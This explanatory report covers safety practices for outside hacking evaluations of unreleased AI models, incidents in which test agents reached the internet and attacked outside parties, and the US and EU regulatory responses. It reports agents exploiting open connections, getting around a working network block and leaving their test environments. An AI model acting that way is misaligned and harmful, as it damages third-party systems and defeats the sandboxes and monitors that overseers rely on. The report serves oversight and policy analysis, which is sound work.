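Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These practices apply in full to hacking evaluations that partners run with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the July incidents and resumed them under these terms. It says it also follows the same terms internally.

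Each practice addresses a weakness in Irregular's tests, AISI's test or both:

| Requirement | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| A hardened sandbox with no internet access by default | Internet left open by mistake | Internet opened deliberately |
| A check of the configuration before every evaluation | Would probably have found the fault | No accidental connection to find |
| Tasks that the model can solve in principle | Two models couldn't reach their simulated targets | Some prompts implied there was no permitted solution |
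| Explicit limits on targets, actions and network use | The prompt wrongly told the model it was offline | The prompt listed targets but had no rules for internet use |
| Live monitoring that alerts a person and ends the run | Didn't stop the attacks | General monitoring raised an alert after three days |

Anthropic wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if somebody has left the network open by mistake, and it gives a monitor a clear rule to enforce.

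The requirement for solvable tasks may force some testers to change their methods. Irregular sometimes gives models an impossible task and scores the techniques they try, according to Frenkel in the New York Times article *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* Such a test can measure a weak model's partial progress, but it also encourages a strong model to look for a way around the limits. The test would be much safer on a network with no outbound access.

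The condition for exceptions, reliable detection, is the hardest to meet. AISI contained its incident within an hour of the alert, but the activity had already lasted up to three days, so its monitoring in July would not have qualified. Anthropic doesn't specify a maximum delay or a minimum detection rate, so it largely decides for itself whether detection is reliable.

### Who closes the network and who checks it

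In an outside test, the developer usually runs the model on its own servers and the tester runs the sandbox. Only the tester can change the sandbox's network rules, so the tester has to close the network. The developer should still check that the tester has done so, because the developer chooses to supply the model without its usual safeguards and can withdraw the model.

Each side also has evidence the other may lack. The developer's servers receive the prompts and the results of the model's commands, while the tester's gateway records the connections. The two sides therefore need to agree before a test which of them will compare the records.

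Contracts often don't cover this, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. A customer can define the targets and stop conditions correctly and still depend on infrastructure it can't inspect. The commentary proposes that each evaluation leave a record of the version that ran, its configuration, who approved it and what changed. A tester who finds a faulty setting three months later can then tell the customer which runs the setting affected.

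*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends shared technical, procedural and contractual controls for outside testers, including access that expires. A tester could treat an internet connection the same way, by having a named person approve it for one test and a rule close it afterwards.

A contract can divide responsibility between the developer and the tester, but the people whose systems a model attacks aren't parties to it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an article in *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. This would give developers a strong reason to check a tester's network, but it shouldn't excuse the tester, which is better placed to prevent faults there.

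### Promised standards and US guidance

In August, Irregular promised a white paper on safe practices for hacking evaluations, including standards for internet access, and OpenAI said it would contribute. By early December, Irregular did not appear to have published the paper. OpenAI also planned to bring together other AI companies, independent evaluators and national AI institutes, and to review how it assesses requests for internet access in outside tests.

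The US government moved faster. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while training and evaluating "super intelligence". Federal agencies use that term for AI in general under a recent executive order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

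The agencies recommend a strict allowlist, with a monitored gateway for any access a task requires. This allows connected tests but not unrestricted ones like AISI's. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies also advise operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Senior leaders should approve the risk before a run starts. After an incident, operators should confirm that their outbound allowlists, monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

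The agencies ask companies to report near misses as well as incidents. They define a near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. An open connection that no model had used yet could qualify. Such reports would help other testers look for the same fault, but they are voluntary.

The guidance does little for outside victims because the agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half of them reached an outside party. None of these victims was training or evaluating AI at the time.

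### The European Commission's questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. On 1 September, it announced its first requests for information, to dozens of companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

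The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office reportedly found them insufficient.

The office sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said the Act requires developers of very capable models to use outside testers. A developer therefore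 can't avoid divided responsibility by doing all its own testing.

The companies may have a legal defence. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside the Act. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

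The official's interpretation best fits the OpenAI case, because the agents got around a working block. It is harder to apply to Irregular's tests, where the models used a connection that was already open, and harder still to a test like AISI's, where the tester provided the connection. If the Commission relied only on escape, a developer whose partner left the network open could be in a stronger legal position than one whose model broke through a barrier. The exception for real-world conditions might apply more easily to a deliberately connected test, though the Commission would have to show that a hacking exercise counts as testing in real-world conditions.

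As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation and was still assessing the two companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Proceedings could begin in December or January, and a company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3 per cent of its annual sales. People familiar with the matter said the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument would not require a model to have escaped, so it could also cover a network that somebody left open.
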